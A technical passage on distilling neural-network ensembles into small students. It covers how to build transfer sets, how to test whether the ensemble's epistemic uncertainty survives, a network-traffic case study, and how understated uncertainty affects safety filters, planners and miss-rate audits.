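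Both methods take small steps from training images, so they cover the area near the data but don't cover distant regions. They complement auxiliary data but can't replace it.

### When the student can't match its own transfer set

Good transfer inputs help only if the student learns to match the teacher on them. Stanton and colleagues measured this by agreement, the share of images for which the student and teacher choose the same class.

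On an easy task, adding inputs was enough for the student to match its teacher closely. A small digit classifier trained on 200 images was distilled into an identical network, using 60,000 digit images and up to about 698,000 other handwritten characters. The two networks agreed on more than 99% of test digits.

Stanton and colleagues distilled a network into a student with the same architecture on CIFAR-100. The student agreed with its teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 synthetic images in the transfer set. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) had found that students matched the largest teachers worst and attributed this to the students' lower capacity, but lower capacity can't explain a mismatch between networks with the same architecture. Stanton and colleagues also found that using larger students hardly improved agreement with an ensemble.

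With an ensemble of five as the teacher, mixup was the best way of varying the images. It reached 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature. But mixup worsened the students Park and colleagues trained on housing data, so its value seems to depend on the data.

Even 86% overstates how much the student copied, because two accurate networks often agree just by both being right. Networks with accuracies of 75% and 95%, for example, must agree on at least 70% of images. As a control, Stanton and colleagues distilled students from a different teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher almost as well as its own students did.

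The main cause was that training failed to find a good solution. When Stanton and colleagues combined rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, a student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only about 60% of the altered training images. With a smaller network, extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs raised agreement on the training images only from 79% to 83%. Agreement reached nearly 100% when they started the student's weights 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's, so a good solution existed that training from random weights didn't reach. This method can't be used to distil an ensemble, which has no single set of weights to start from.

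A varied transfer set thus gives the student more information about the teacher but also makes the teacher harder to match. The extra variety can still be worthwhile. The combined alterations gave the lowest agreement between student and teacher on the transfer set, but higher agreement on test images than some milder alterations did.

Newer work also finds that students copy their teachers imperfectly. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement between student and teacher stayed below 100% for every dataset and dataset size, although students that agreed more with the teacher also gained more accuracy from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance in language models. A good task score is therefore poor evidence that a student copied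 its teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) makes this argument for distillation in general and recommends that developers report what the student lost.

These studies compared single predictions. A student that also has to reproduce the spread of the members' predictions has more to learn, so it probably copies that spread even less accurately.

### Building a transfer set for high-dimensional inputs

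No transfer set can cover every possible image or text, so the aim is to cover the kinds of unfamiliar input the system may plausibly receive. The experiments above suggest the following procedure, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. List the kinds of unfamiliar input that could occur in use. For a camera on a vehicle, these might include snow, a dirty lens, roads in another country and animals that aren't among the classes. Collect unlabelled examples of each.

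2. Set aside some kinds completely for testing. If images of snow appear in both the transfer set and the test set, the test can't show how the student handles a kind of input it has never seen.

3. Run every ensemble member on the collected inputs and measure their disagreement. If the members agree about a kind of unfamiliar input, adding it will teach the student to report low epistemic uncertainty there. That is a faithful copy of a bad signal, and the remedy is a better teacher or a separate detector.

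4. Combine the teacher's training inputs with unlabelled inputs from the same source and the auxiliary data. The experiments give no rule for the proportions. Malinin and colleagues used 50,000 ordinary and 50,000 auxiliary images for each CIFAR task, which is a reasonable starting point.

5. Query the teacher on exactly the version of each input that the student will see. Malinin and colleagues ran their ensemble on the original images and then trained the student on shifted, flipped and rotated copies with the same targets. This saves computation, but the student never learns whether the members disagree more about the altered copies.

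6. Add perturbed inputs if the student has separate members and the extra training time is affordable. The same principle can guide the choice of real inputs. After a first round of training, one can search a large unlabelled collection for inputs on which the teacher's members disagree and the student reports little disagreement, then add those to the transfer set.

7. Compare the student's disagreement with the teacher's on the transfer set itself, on new inputs of the same kinds, and on the kinds set aside. A mismatch on the transfer set is a training problem, and more inputs may make it worse. If the student matches there but not on new inputs of the same kinds, it needs more examples of them. If it fails only on the kinds set aside, the transfer set is too narrow. Adding those kinds may fix the failure, but they can then no longer serve as a test, so the developer has to find new ones.

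## Testing whether the uncertainty survived

A distilled student can be accurate and well calibrated even after losing most of the ensemble's disagreement, and no single measure detects every form of this loss. A sensible order is to test the student on familiar data, compare it with its teacher input by input, test it on unfamiliar inputs, and then compare it with similar networks trained without a teacher.

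It helps to decide what the uncertainty is for before testing it. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled, and found that some methods near the top on one task were near the bottom on another. One task is to detect unfamiliar inputs. The best possible score for this is the ratio of how common an input is among unfamiliar inputs to how common it is among familiar ones, which doesn't depend on whether the model gets the input wrong. Another task is to find the inputs where the model's expected loss is furthest above that of the best possible predictor. A photograph of a dog in strange lighting may be unfamiliar but easy to classify, so a score that works well for one task can be poor for the other.

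### Accuracy and calibration on familiar data

The easiest test is to measure accuracy, NLL and ECE on held-out data from the training source, which can identify students that failed to train properly. For a fair comparison, each model should first have its own temperature fitted on validation data. Otherwise one student can look better calibrated than another only because its training softened its probabilities. For a Dirichlet student, temperature scaling divides the logits and so also changes the total concentration, which is why its mutual information should be computed from the original logits.

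Calibration is not a reliable guide to how well a student detects unfamiliar inputs. Ryabinin and colleagues' ImageNet student was well calibrated but not good at detecting them, while Wang and colleagues' interval student detected them well despite poor calibration.

### Agreement with the teacher, input by input

The next test runs the teacher and the student on the same inputs and compares their mutual information on each one. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely their rankings of the inputs agree, from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures how far apart the values are.

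Uncertainty estimates can become better ordered while their values become less accurate. Park, Yeom and colleagues used draft models with 1 billion parameters to estimate the uncertainty of a language model with 8 billion. When the drafts differed only in their starting noise, training them raised the rank correlation with the large model's uncertainty from 0.819 to 0.884, but also raised the RMSE from 0.572 to 0.593.

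The correlation should be calculated separately for familiar inputs and for each kind of unfamiliar input. Suppose half the test inputs are familiar, and the ensemble and the student both give every unfamiliar input a higher score than every familiar one. Even if the student ranks the inputs within each half at random, the rank correlation over all the inputs is about 0.75.

An alarm also flags only the most uncertain inputs, so agreement at the top of the ranking matters most. *Uncertainty Modeling for Multi-Objective RTA Interception with Distillation Acceleration* (2025) compares the rankings before and after distillation separately for the least and the most uncertain inputs, and counts how many samples each model would pass on to later stages. For an alarm that flags 5% of inputs, one can check how many of the teacher's top 5% are also in the student's top 5%, compared with the roughly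 one in twenty expected from a random ranking.

### Ranking and scale

Like AUROC, rank correlation ignores the scale of the scores. Suppose a student's disagreement is exactly a fourteenth of its teacher's on every input, which is about the average reduction for Tran and colleagues' multi-head student on CIFAR-10. The student's rank correlation with the teacher is 1 and its AUROC is the same as the teacher's, but an alarm that keeps the teacher's threshold of, say, 0.1 nats is useless.

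| Input to an animal classifier | Teacher's disagreement | Student's disagreement | Teacher raises alarm | Student raises alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 0.01 | 0.0007 | No | No |
| Blurred animal | 0.08 | 0.006 | No | No |
| House number | 0.40 | 0.029 | Yes | No |
| X-ray | 0.90 | 0.064 | Yes | No |

The student would flag an input only where the teacher's disagreement reached 1.4 nats, out of a maximum of 2.3 for ten classes. Setting the threshold from the student's own scores fixes this, for example by using the value that 5% of held-out familiar inputs exceed.

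Low disagreement is therefore not a fault in itself. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) describes a compact ensemble trained on CIFAR-100 that had lower mutual information than a deep ensemble. But its average mutual information was 3.4 times as high on unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 as on familiar images, compared with 3.2 times for the deep ensemble.

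A new threshold may not help if the disagreement shrinks more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Suppose the teacher's disagreement averages 0.04 nats on familiar images and 0.40 on unfamiliar ones. If the student keeps half of the disagreement on familiar images but only a twentieth on unfamiliar ones, it averages 0.02 nats on both. Dividing the student's average by the teacher's, separately for each kind of input, reveals this problem.

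### Detecting near and far unfamiliar inputs

The kinds of input kept out of the transfer set for testing should include both near ones, such as new classes that resemble the known ones, and far ones, such as completely different images.

AUROC is the usual measure, but a detector needs a threshold, which the developer has to choose without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out that many benchmarks in effect choose a new threshold for each unfamiliar dataset. They tested the existing detector ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network with a single threshold, set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images.

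| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Missed at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% |
| LSUN scenes | 97.9% | 11.4% |
| SVHN digits | 89.9% | 50.9% |

An AUROC of 90% sounds good, but the alarm missed half of the digits.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also propose a measure that rewards a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar scores. It averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over every threshold from 0 to 1. For scores in that range, this works out as

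$$\mathrm{AUTC}=\tfrac12\big(1+\text{average familiar score}-\text{average unfamiliar score}\big),$$

where lower is better and 0.5 means the averages are equal. If a teacher's averages are 0.05 and 0.45, its AUTC is 0.30. Dividing its scores by fourteen raises the AUTC to 0.49, while the AUROC stays the same. The measure thus reveals a loss of scale, but stretching the student's scores to fill the range would hide the loss again.

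An average over a test set can also hide a region where the student is confidently wrong. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar images include 50 X-rays. The student gives the X-rays uncertainty scores like those of familiar images, and gives all the others higher scores than any familiar image. Its AUROC is 97.5%, even though it can't recognise X-rays as unfamiliar at all. Separate results for each kind of input would show this, as would a list of the inputs on which the teacher's disagreement is highest relative to the student's.

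One can also search deliberately for inputs on which the student is confident but the teacher is not. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) introduces attacks that make Dirichlet networks confident on out-of-distribution inputs. A similar search on a distilled student could start from inputs on which the teacher is uncertain and look for small changes that make only the student confident.

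### When total uncertainty does the detecting

A student that has lost the ensemble's disagreement can still detect unfamiliar inputs well, because its total entropy may be enough. In large-scale image classification, total entropy is often a better detector than disagreement, even for the full ensemble. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images.

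| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 86.0% |
| Ensemble, total entropy | 88.2% |
| Ensemble, average of the members' entropies | 88.1% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 83.5% |
| Ensemble, average of the members' energies | 90.2% |

The energy score in the last row is computed from a network's logits. Mutual information did worse than a single network's entropy. Xia and Bouganis explain that the members were often individually uncertain about unfamiliar images, which left them less room to disagree. With two classes, total entropy can't exceed 0.693 nats, so if the members' entropies average 0.6, mutual information is at most 0.093. Mutual information did best only on ImageNet-O, whose images were selected because a trained network was confident about them.

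Evaluations should report detection results separately for mutual information and total entropy, for both the teacher and the student. If disagreement among the teacher's members detects unfamiliar inputs poorly, a student with a low AUROC may have copied the teacher faithfully, while a high AUROC must come from something other than that disagreement.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, suggest a stricter test. If disagreement between members adds information beyond their average entropy, it should be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar inputs with the same average entropy. Xia and Bouganis made this comparison on three of their datasets and found slightly more disagreement on only one, a set of textures. For a Dirichlet student, the expected aleatoric part of its uncertainty can replace the members' average entropy.

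### Increasing the shift step by step

A test at one level of unfamiliarity can miss the point where the student's uncertainty stops rising. It is better to make the inputs gradually less familiar, for example by rotating images further or adding more noise, and to plot the student's disagreement alongside the teacher's. In Ryabinin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the Dirichlet student was better calibrated than the mean-distilled one at the highest levels of corruption, but not on unaltered images.

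When the correct answers are known, one can also check whether uncertainty rises as fast as error. Tangsali and colleagues define a growth ratio, the relative rise in uncertainty divided by the relative rise in error. For their ensemble's predictions of air pressure on estate cars, the ratio is $1.11/1.35=0.82$. A value below 1 means uncertainty rose proportionally less than error.

For inputs that belong to none of the classes, the student can only be compared with the teacher. If the student keeps a shrinking fraction of the disagreement among the teacher's members as the shift increases, it is losing epistemic uncertainty where it matters most.

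### Students that had no teacher

Some students detect unfamiliar inputs better than their teachers, so a good result doesn't show that the student's ability came from its teacher. Nemani and colleagues attribute their Dirichlet student's lead over its teacher to side effects, such as early stopping or regularisation from the Dirichlet output.

The basic control is a network trained directly on labels, with the same design, data and training time as the distilled network, and evaluated with and without temperature scaling. A second control uses label smoothing, which softens the labels. With a strength of 0.05, the correct class gets a target of about 0.95 and the rest is spread over all the classes. Distillation also uses softened targets, so this control shows how much of the benefit comes from softening alone.

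Even when distillation works as intended, a control can change the conclusion. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict how much a language model's answers to a question would vary in meaning. Its teacher was the variation among 32 sampled answers, not an ensemble. On trivia questions, the student predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 70.8%, slightly better than the 69.9% from sampling. But a similar small network trained on whether past answers were correct reached 77.1%. Unlike that simpler network, the student also produces a full distribution that can score individual answers.

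### A year of network traffic

The most thorough use of such controls is in Abbasi's September 2026 study of neural networks that classify encrypted internet traffic. The classifiers identify which web service a connection belongs to from the sizes, directions and timing of its first 30 packets and some summary statistics. The data cover a year of traffic on the Czech national research network. The classifiers were trained on 102 services and tested on others withheld as unknown traffic. Eleven of these were from categories missing from the training data (far), and eight were from categories included in it (near).

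The main teacher was an ensemble of five networks with 11.3 million parameters in total. The student had about 101,000 parameters, 112 times fewer. Abbasi trained all the models at three points in the year and tested them on 18 windows, most of them four weeks long, up to 35 weeks after training. Abbasi pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before computing any results on the test windows. The results supported two of the ten hypotheses, contradicted three, and failed to support the other five.

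| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| A student's scores follow its own teacher more than another equally accurate one | Supported |
| Distillation beats temperature scaling and label smoothing (two scores) | Not supported for either score |
| The teacher's lead in detection grows over time (two scores) | Reversed for both scores |
| A distilled student relies more on a planted shortcut | Not supported |
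| A teacher that relies on a shortcut makes its student overconfident | Supported |
| Such a teacher makes its student worse at detection | Reversed |
| Distribution distillation detects better than mean distillation (two scores) | Not supported for either score |

The two scores are the maximum probability and the energy score, $\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. A low energy score suggests an unknown service. The next table gives NLL after temperature scaling and AUROC in percent. The last column uses the Mahalanobis distance from the network's internal features to the nearest class average, which accounts for how the features vary together. This column gives the difference from the student trained on labels, in percentage points.

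| Network | NLL | AUROC, energy | AUROC, maximum probability | AUROC difference, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, five members | 0.447 | 83.6 | 86.8 | +7.3 |
| Student, labels only | 0.609 | 83.5 | 84.4 | 0 |
| Student, label smoothing | 0.561 | 81.4 | 83.6 | +8.7 |
| Mean-distilled student, temperature 1 | 0.601 | 83.4 | 84.3 | −0.3 |
| Mean-distilled student, temperature 4 | 0.565 | 80.9 | 82.4 | +7.6 |
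| Dirichlet student | 0.563 | 74.2 | 83.5 | +7.4 |

The Dirichlet student, trained with the loss of Ryabinin and colleagues, had a clearly better NLL than the student trained on labels. But it was the worst detector when scored by energy, with poor results on both near unknowns (69.5%) and far ones (74.9%). It was less than one point behind when scored by maximum probability and far ahead when scored by feature distance.

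The energy result is relevant to disagreement because of how this kind of student is parameterized. $e^{z_k}$ is the concentration parameter for class $k$ before 1 is added, so the energy score is the logarithm of the total concentration, which is meant to represent the members' disagreement. Mutual information also depends on the class probabilities and might have ranked the traffic differently, but Abbasi did not test it.

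There are two more reasons to be cautious about this result. Abbasi capped each target's total concentration at 10,000. With 102 classes, the formula reaches that cap when reverse mutual information falls to 0.005 nats, so all inputs with less disagreement than that get the same target. Abbasi also reports that the ensemble members disagreed little, though the only evidence given is that single members detected unknown traffic almost as well as the ensemble. The result is therefore a warning about using this loss when the members disagree little, and doesn't refute distribution distillation in general.

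In mean distillation at a temperature of 1, which gave the best accuracy in tuning, the student was almost indistinguishable from the control student trained on labels, because the teacher was so confident that its predictions contained little beyond the labels. At a temperature of 4, the student gained the teacher's whole advantage when scored by feature distance, but it lost accuracy and did worse when scored by energy. Label smoothing, which uses no teacher, gained even more by feature distance. Temperature scaling can't account for that gain, since it leaves the features and their distances unchanged.

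To test whether students copied anything specific to their teacher, Abbasi trained a second teacher, a single wide network of similar accuracy, and distilled it into the same student design. Even the student trained on labels ranked traffic more like the ensemble than like the wide network, with rank correlations of 0.749 and 0.707. The test therefore measured how much distillation changed this gap in favour of the student's own teacher. At a temperature of 4, the change was 0.007 for the ensemble and 0.026 for the wide network. In a follow-up, students distilled from two members of the same ensemble each moved towards their own member by about 0.02. Students trained only on the ensemble's top choices didn't move at all, so the copied pattern came from the probabilities.

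Copying a teacher more closely sometimes made the student worse at detecting unknown inputs. On near unknowns, the student trained on labels had an AUROC of 84.6% using the energy score, compared with 80.5% for the ensemble. Distillation at a temperature of 4 lowered the student's AUROC to 78.8%.

The small student deteriorated more slowly than the ensemble as traffic changed, the opposite of what Abbasi expected. For the earliest training date, the ensemble's energy AUROC fell from 86.9% to 78.4% over the year, while the AUROC of the student distilled at a temperature of 1 fell from 85.4% to 79.3%. The student overtook the ensemble on this measure for two of the three training dates. Measured by maximum probability, the ensemble stayed ahead, though its lead shrank.

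In the shortcut experiment, some teachers were trained with an added feature that revealed part of the answer. Their students did not receive this feature, but still became more overconfident than students of teachers trained without it, with an ECE 0.9 points higher. However, their detection by energy improved by 2 points.

Abbasi concludes that someone who only wants a small network that detects unknown traffic has no reason to train a large one first and distil its outputs. The study used one dataset, small teachers and simulated unknown services, and its feature-distance results come from analyses added after the main results were known. But it could not have reached any of its main findings about distillation without the controls.

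### Signs of success and failure

A student that fails the comparison with controls can still be a useful detector, but its usefulness doesn't come from the ensemble. The other failures are more serious for anyone who wants to replace the ensemble with the student.

| Test | Sign of a pass | Sign of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | Accuracy and NLL are close to the teacher's after temperature scaling | The student is no better than one trained on labels |
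| Order of inputs | Rank correlation with the teacher is high within each kind of input | Correlation is high only when all kinds are pooled |
| Scale | The student keeps a similar fraction of the teacher's disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar inputs | The fraction is much smaller on unfamiliar inputs |
| Fixed threshold | One threshold, set on the student's own familiar scores, catches most inputs of every kind | AUROC is high, but the alarm misses most inputs of some kind |
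| Source of the signal | Mutual information helps detection wherever it does for the teacher | Only total entropy still detects unfamiliar inputs |
| Confident regions | Inputs that only the teacher flags are few and scattered | They cluster in one kind of input |
| Increasing shift | Disagreement rises along with the teacher's | It levels off or falls while the teacher's keeps rising |
| Students without a teacher | The distilled student detects better than all of them, whichever score is used | Label smoothing or plain training does as well |
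| Change of teacher | The student's scores move towards its own teacher's | They are equally close to those of a teacher it never learned from |

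## Relying on a distilled model in a safety argument

A common safety rule lets a system act only while its uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise, the system stops, switches to a simpler controller or asks a person. If the uncertainty comes from a distilled student, the rule is safe only if dangerous unfamiliar inputs rarely score below the threshold. The miss rate is the fraction of these inputs that do.

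### What the rule needs from the student

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day, and one input in 10,000 is both unfamiliar and dangerous to act on. It then receives 100 such inputs a day. It acts on one of them if its miss rate is 1%, and on 40 if its miss rate is 40%.

Average calibration gives almost no information about this number. If the student is 99% confident and wrong on those 100 inputs but perfectly calibrated on all others, its ECE over the whole day is at most about 0.01 percentage points, which is too small for any ordinary calibration test to detect.

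A safety argument needs direct evidence of how often the distilled model fails to raise an alarm when it should, measured at the threshold the system will use and on the kinds of inputs it will receive. The system also needs a safe response to an alarm, since a drone can't switch off its motors whenever the model's uncertainty is high. False alarms have to be rare enough that operators don't raise the threshold to get rid of them.

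### How a planner finds the student's errors

A planner picks the action sequence that the model scores highest, so it is more likely to choose a plan if the model overestimates how good that plan is.

Suppose the student is wrongly confident about one candidate plan in 1,000 and predicts an excellent result for it. A system that tries one plan at random runs into this error 0.1% of the time. A planner that compares 9,000 independent candidates has a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one such plan, and will then probably choose one.

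*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect in image-based world models. The planner tried 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds and moved its search towards the best ones. In a task that required steering through a door in a wall, its success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The model's predicted cost, which is lower for plans it rates as better, kept falling throughout.

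Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them.

The bad plans were hard to recognise from the model's predictions. On the wall task, the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example identified them no better than chance (AUROC 47%), because the model predicted realistic endings for plans that failed. These tests didn't measure ensemble disagreement, which might have worked better. However, the bad plans on this task exploited incorrect position labels in the training data, and ensemble members trained on the same labels could well share the error.

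Planners that follow the model's gradients have a similar problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that these planners often propose action sequences unlike the training data, and that small errors then build up over the rollout. Its first remedy is to add the planner's own trajectories to the training data. The equivalent for distillation would be to expand the transfer set with states the planner visits.

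Penalising uncertain plans helps only if the student's uncertainty estimates are accurate, because the planner searches for plans that combine a good predicted result with low reported uncertainty. If the student is wrongly confident in some region outside its transfer set, the penalty steers the planner towards that region.

### Limiting rollouts and actions by disagreement

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent trains on rollouts of a learned dynamics model and so needs less real experience. Recent work uses disagreement among the members of a full ensemble to decide where to trust the model.

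Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, start each rollout from a state the agent has really visited and end it when disagreement exceeds a threshold. Their theory bounds how much the model can overestimate the agent's total reward, or return, while rollouts stay inside a trusted set of states:

$$\text{true return}\ \ge\ \text{model's return}-2r_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t(t+1)\,\Delta .$$

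Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. $\Delta$ is the model's worst error anywhere in the trusted set, on a scale from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a completely wrong one. With rewards of at most 1, ten steps and almost no discounting, a worst error of 0.01 means the bound allows an overestimate of up to 1.1. If the model is completely wrong in even one trusted state, the bound rises to 110, which guarantees nothing because the return can't exceed 10.

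Measuring $\Delta$ requires knowing the true dynamics, so the method uses disagreement between ensemble members instead. This assumes that the members are accurate wherever they agree.

A position paper from June 2026, *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, adds a second rule that ends a rollout when its accumulated uncertainty passes a limit, because small errors build up even in trusted states. The paper describes a one-wheeled robot that learned to race this way and clearly outperformed a conventional controller after 11 minutes of real driving.

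Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026), also trains a safety filter, which replaces a dangerous action with the nearest permitted one. The filter trains entirely inside the learned model. It receives a reward for each step the system spends in states that are safe and where the model is certain, and a large penalty if the system leaves them. The filtered agent then collects real data, which enlarges the region where the model is certain and makes the next filter less restrictive.

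During training on a simulated walking robot and a cart that balances a pole, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods it was compared with. But the filter is safe in reality only if the model is accurate throughout the region it treats as certain. The June paper acknowledges that Dyna-SAuR gives no rigorous guarantee.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a safety filter called UPSi. Before each action, UPSi calculates a region that should contain every state the system could reach over the next few steps. This region must stay within both the safety limits and the model's certain set, where its epistemic uncertainty is low. The paper proves that the region contains every state the system can actually reach if, among other conditions, the model has negligible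 bias inside the certain set. The experiments used a simplified version of the method.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a safety filter for robots that rely on cameras. It works on a world model's latent state, a compact internal summary of the images, and treats high ensemble disagreement as a failure to avoid. In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The arm failed in 41% of trials without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty and 20% with one that used it. The share of trials that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%.

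### Which steps an overconfident student would break

None of these experiments used a distilled student, but the rules themselves show what would happen if a student reported too little disagreement.

| Use of disagreement | Effect of understating it |
|---|---|
| End a rollout in uncertain states | The rollout continues, and the agent learns from wrong predictions |
| End a rollout when accumulated uncertainty is too high | The rollout runs on after large errors have built up |
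| Train a filter to avoid uncertain states | The filter earns rewards for entering them |
| Keep predicted states inside a certain set | The set includes states where the model is wrong |
| Calculate the chance of entering a forbidden area | The chance comes out too low |
| Explore where the model lacks knowledge | The agent doesn't collect the data that would correct the model |

UPSi includes a state in its certain set only if the ratio of aleatoric variance to total variance is high enough, say at least 0.8. If the aleatoric and epistemic variances are both 1, the ratio is 0.5 and UPSi excludes the state. If a student outputs only a tenth of that epistemic variance, the ratio rises to 0.91 and UPSi allows the state. UPSi widens its predicted region only for aleatoric noise and approximation error, so once a state is in the certain set, nothing else allows for epistemic error.

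*Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that estimates the probability that a plan enters a forbidden area and penalises plans for which it is too high. Suppose a robot's predicted position is 2 metres from a ledge, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Under a normal distribution, the chance of going over is 2.3%. If the distilled model instead predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the calculated chance falls to 0.003%. A planner that rejects any plan with a risk above 1% would then accept this one.

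Seo and colleagues showed how sensitive a filter can be to its threshold. In their experiment, a simulated car had to avoid an area that was missing from the training data. The filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with a calibrated threshold, but only 43% with the threshold raised by 0.3. A student whose scores were all 0.3 too low would have the same effect if it kept the ensemble's threshold.

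### Auditing the miss rate

The simplest direct evidence comes from an audit in which developers fix the student and its threshold, draw independent unfamiliar inputs on which acting would be dangerous, and count how many score below the threshold.

If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ inputs is $(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.01$ and $n=299$, this is 4.95%. So if 299 inputs produce no miss, the developers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

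| Misses allowed | Inputs needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Showing that the miss rate is lower takes more inputs, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 inputs without a miss. Developers have to choose the audit size in advance, because adding inputs after a miss until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the stated confidence. If they retrain the student or change its threshold, they need a new sample.

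The inputs also have to be independent. Three hundred frames from one video may amount to little more than one observation. Singh had 10,000 recorded moments of a robot's movement, but they came from ten episodes and contained only 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps.

The most important limit is that the audit result applies only to the distribution from which the developers drew the inputs. Suppose overturned lorries appear in 0.5% of the images in that distribution for a vehicle's camera, and the student misses all of them. An audit of 299 images has a 22% chance of including no overturned lorries. If the student makes no other mistakes, its miss rate is 0.5%, so the conclusion that the rate is below 1% would be correct. But the miss rate would be higher on a road where overturned lorries are more common.

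Auditing each kind of input separately would reveal such a weakness, but ten audits need at least 2,990 inputs. For 95% confidence that all ten conclusions are correct, each audit needs 528 inputs, or 5,280 in total. These audits still don't cover kinds of input that nobody thought of.

A planner also changes the distribution of states, because it searches for states with high ratings. Randomly chosen states can't represent the ones it reaches, so auditors have to run the complete system, with the same student, planner and search length. Each planning problem then counts as one independent observation. Tian and colleagues execute the plan in simulation after every round of search, which also shows whether more planning makes the results worse.

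Developers also have to decide what counts as a miss. The true outcome, where available, is a better standard than the teacher's output, which may contain errors that all the ensemble members share.

### Conformal prediction has the same limit

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from data without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. Developers collect scores on $n$ familiar inputs and choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$. The threshold is the $k$th smallest score, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. With 99 inputs and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 95th smallest score. The score of another familiar input then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

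The guarantee requires the old and new inputs to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint distribution. This holds for independent draws from one source, but not for successive moments in a robot's movement, because each depends on the ones before. Seo and colleagues therefore calculate one score for each whole trajectory and set the threshold from those scores.

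The 5% guarantee limits false alarms on familiar inputs, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the student misses. A student whose scores have the same distribution on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones still meets the guarantee, yet it misses about 95% of the unfamiliar inputs.

Developers can instead calibrate on dangerous unfamiliar inputs. If they set the threshold at the lowest score among 99 such inputs, a new input from the same distribution has at most a 1% chance of scoring below it. This takes fewer inputs than the audit because the 1% bound holds only on average over possible calibration samples. An unlucky sample can give a threshold with a higher miss rate. Like the audit, this method doesn't cover states that a planner selects or new kinds of input.

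Singh used a similar method to rescale the spread of a robot model's predictions. The spread had to be multiplied by 6.6 for one-step forecasts and by 42 for 368-step forecasts, so no single constant would have worked. Multipliers fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth brought one-standard-deviation intervals close to their intended coverage, but two-standard-deviation intervals covered only 84% of outcomes at 100 steps instead of the expected 95%. When Singh trained new models and tested them on episodes not used in training, the multipliers passed only 72 of 180 checks. None of these tests included a planner searching for errors.

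### Combining the student with its ensemble

Developers can keep running the ensemble, either on every input or only on some. The table compares the designs for an ensemble of ten members and a student the size of one member. It measures compute in runs of a single network.

Suppose the system receives 100 dangerous unfamiliar inputs. The student flags 60 of them. The ensemble would flag 58 of those 60 and 37 of the 40 that the student misses, for a total of 95. The student also flags 5% of all inputs, and the separate detector catches half of the student's misses.

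| Design | Average cost per input | Dangerous inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble on every input | 10 | 5 |
| Student alone | 1 | 40 |
| Student, with the ensemble deciding doubtful inputs | 1.5 | 42 |
| Student, with the ensemble checking a random 1% | 1.1 | 39.6 |
| Student, with the ensemble on both | 1.6 | 41.6 |
| Student and a separate distance-based detector | 1, plus the distance calculation | 20 |

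Sending the ensemble only the inputs that the student flags can't correct an overconfident student, because the ensemble never processes the 40 inputs that the student failed to flag. The design misses two more inputs than the student alone, because the ensemble clears two that the student had rightly flagged. It does raise fewer false alarms, which is useful when stopping is disruptive.

Random checks prevent few individual accidents, but they can reveal a weakness in the student. If the ensemble checks a random 1% of inputs, the student must make 299 confident misses that the ensemble would flag before there is a 95% chance of catching at least one. Random checks suit systems in which single errors are tolerable and developers can correct the student, but they are a poor fit where one error can kill someone.

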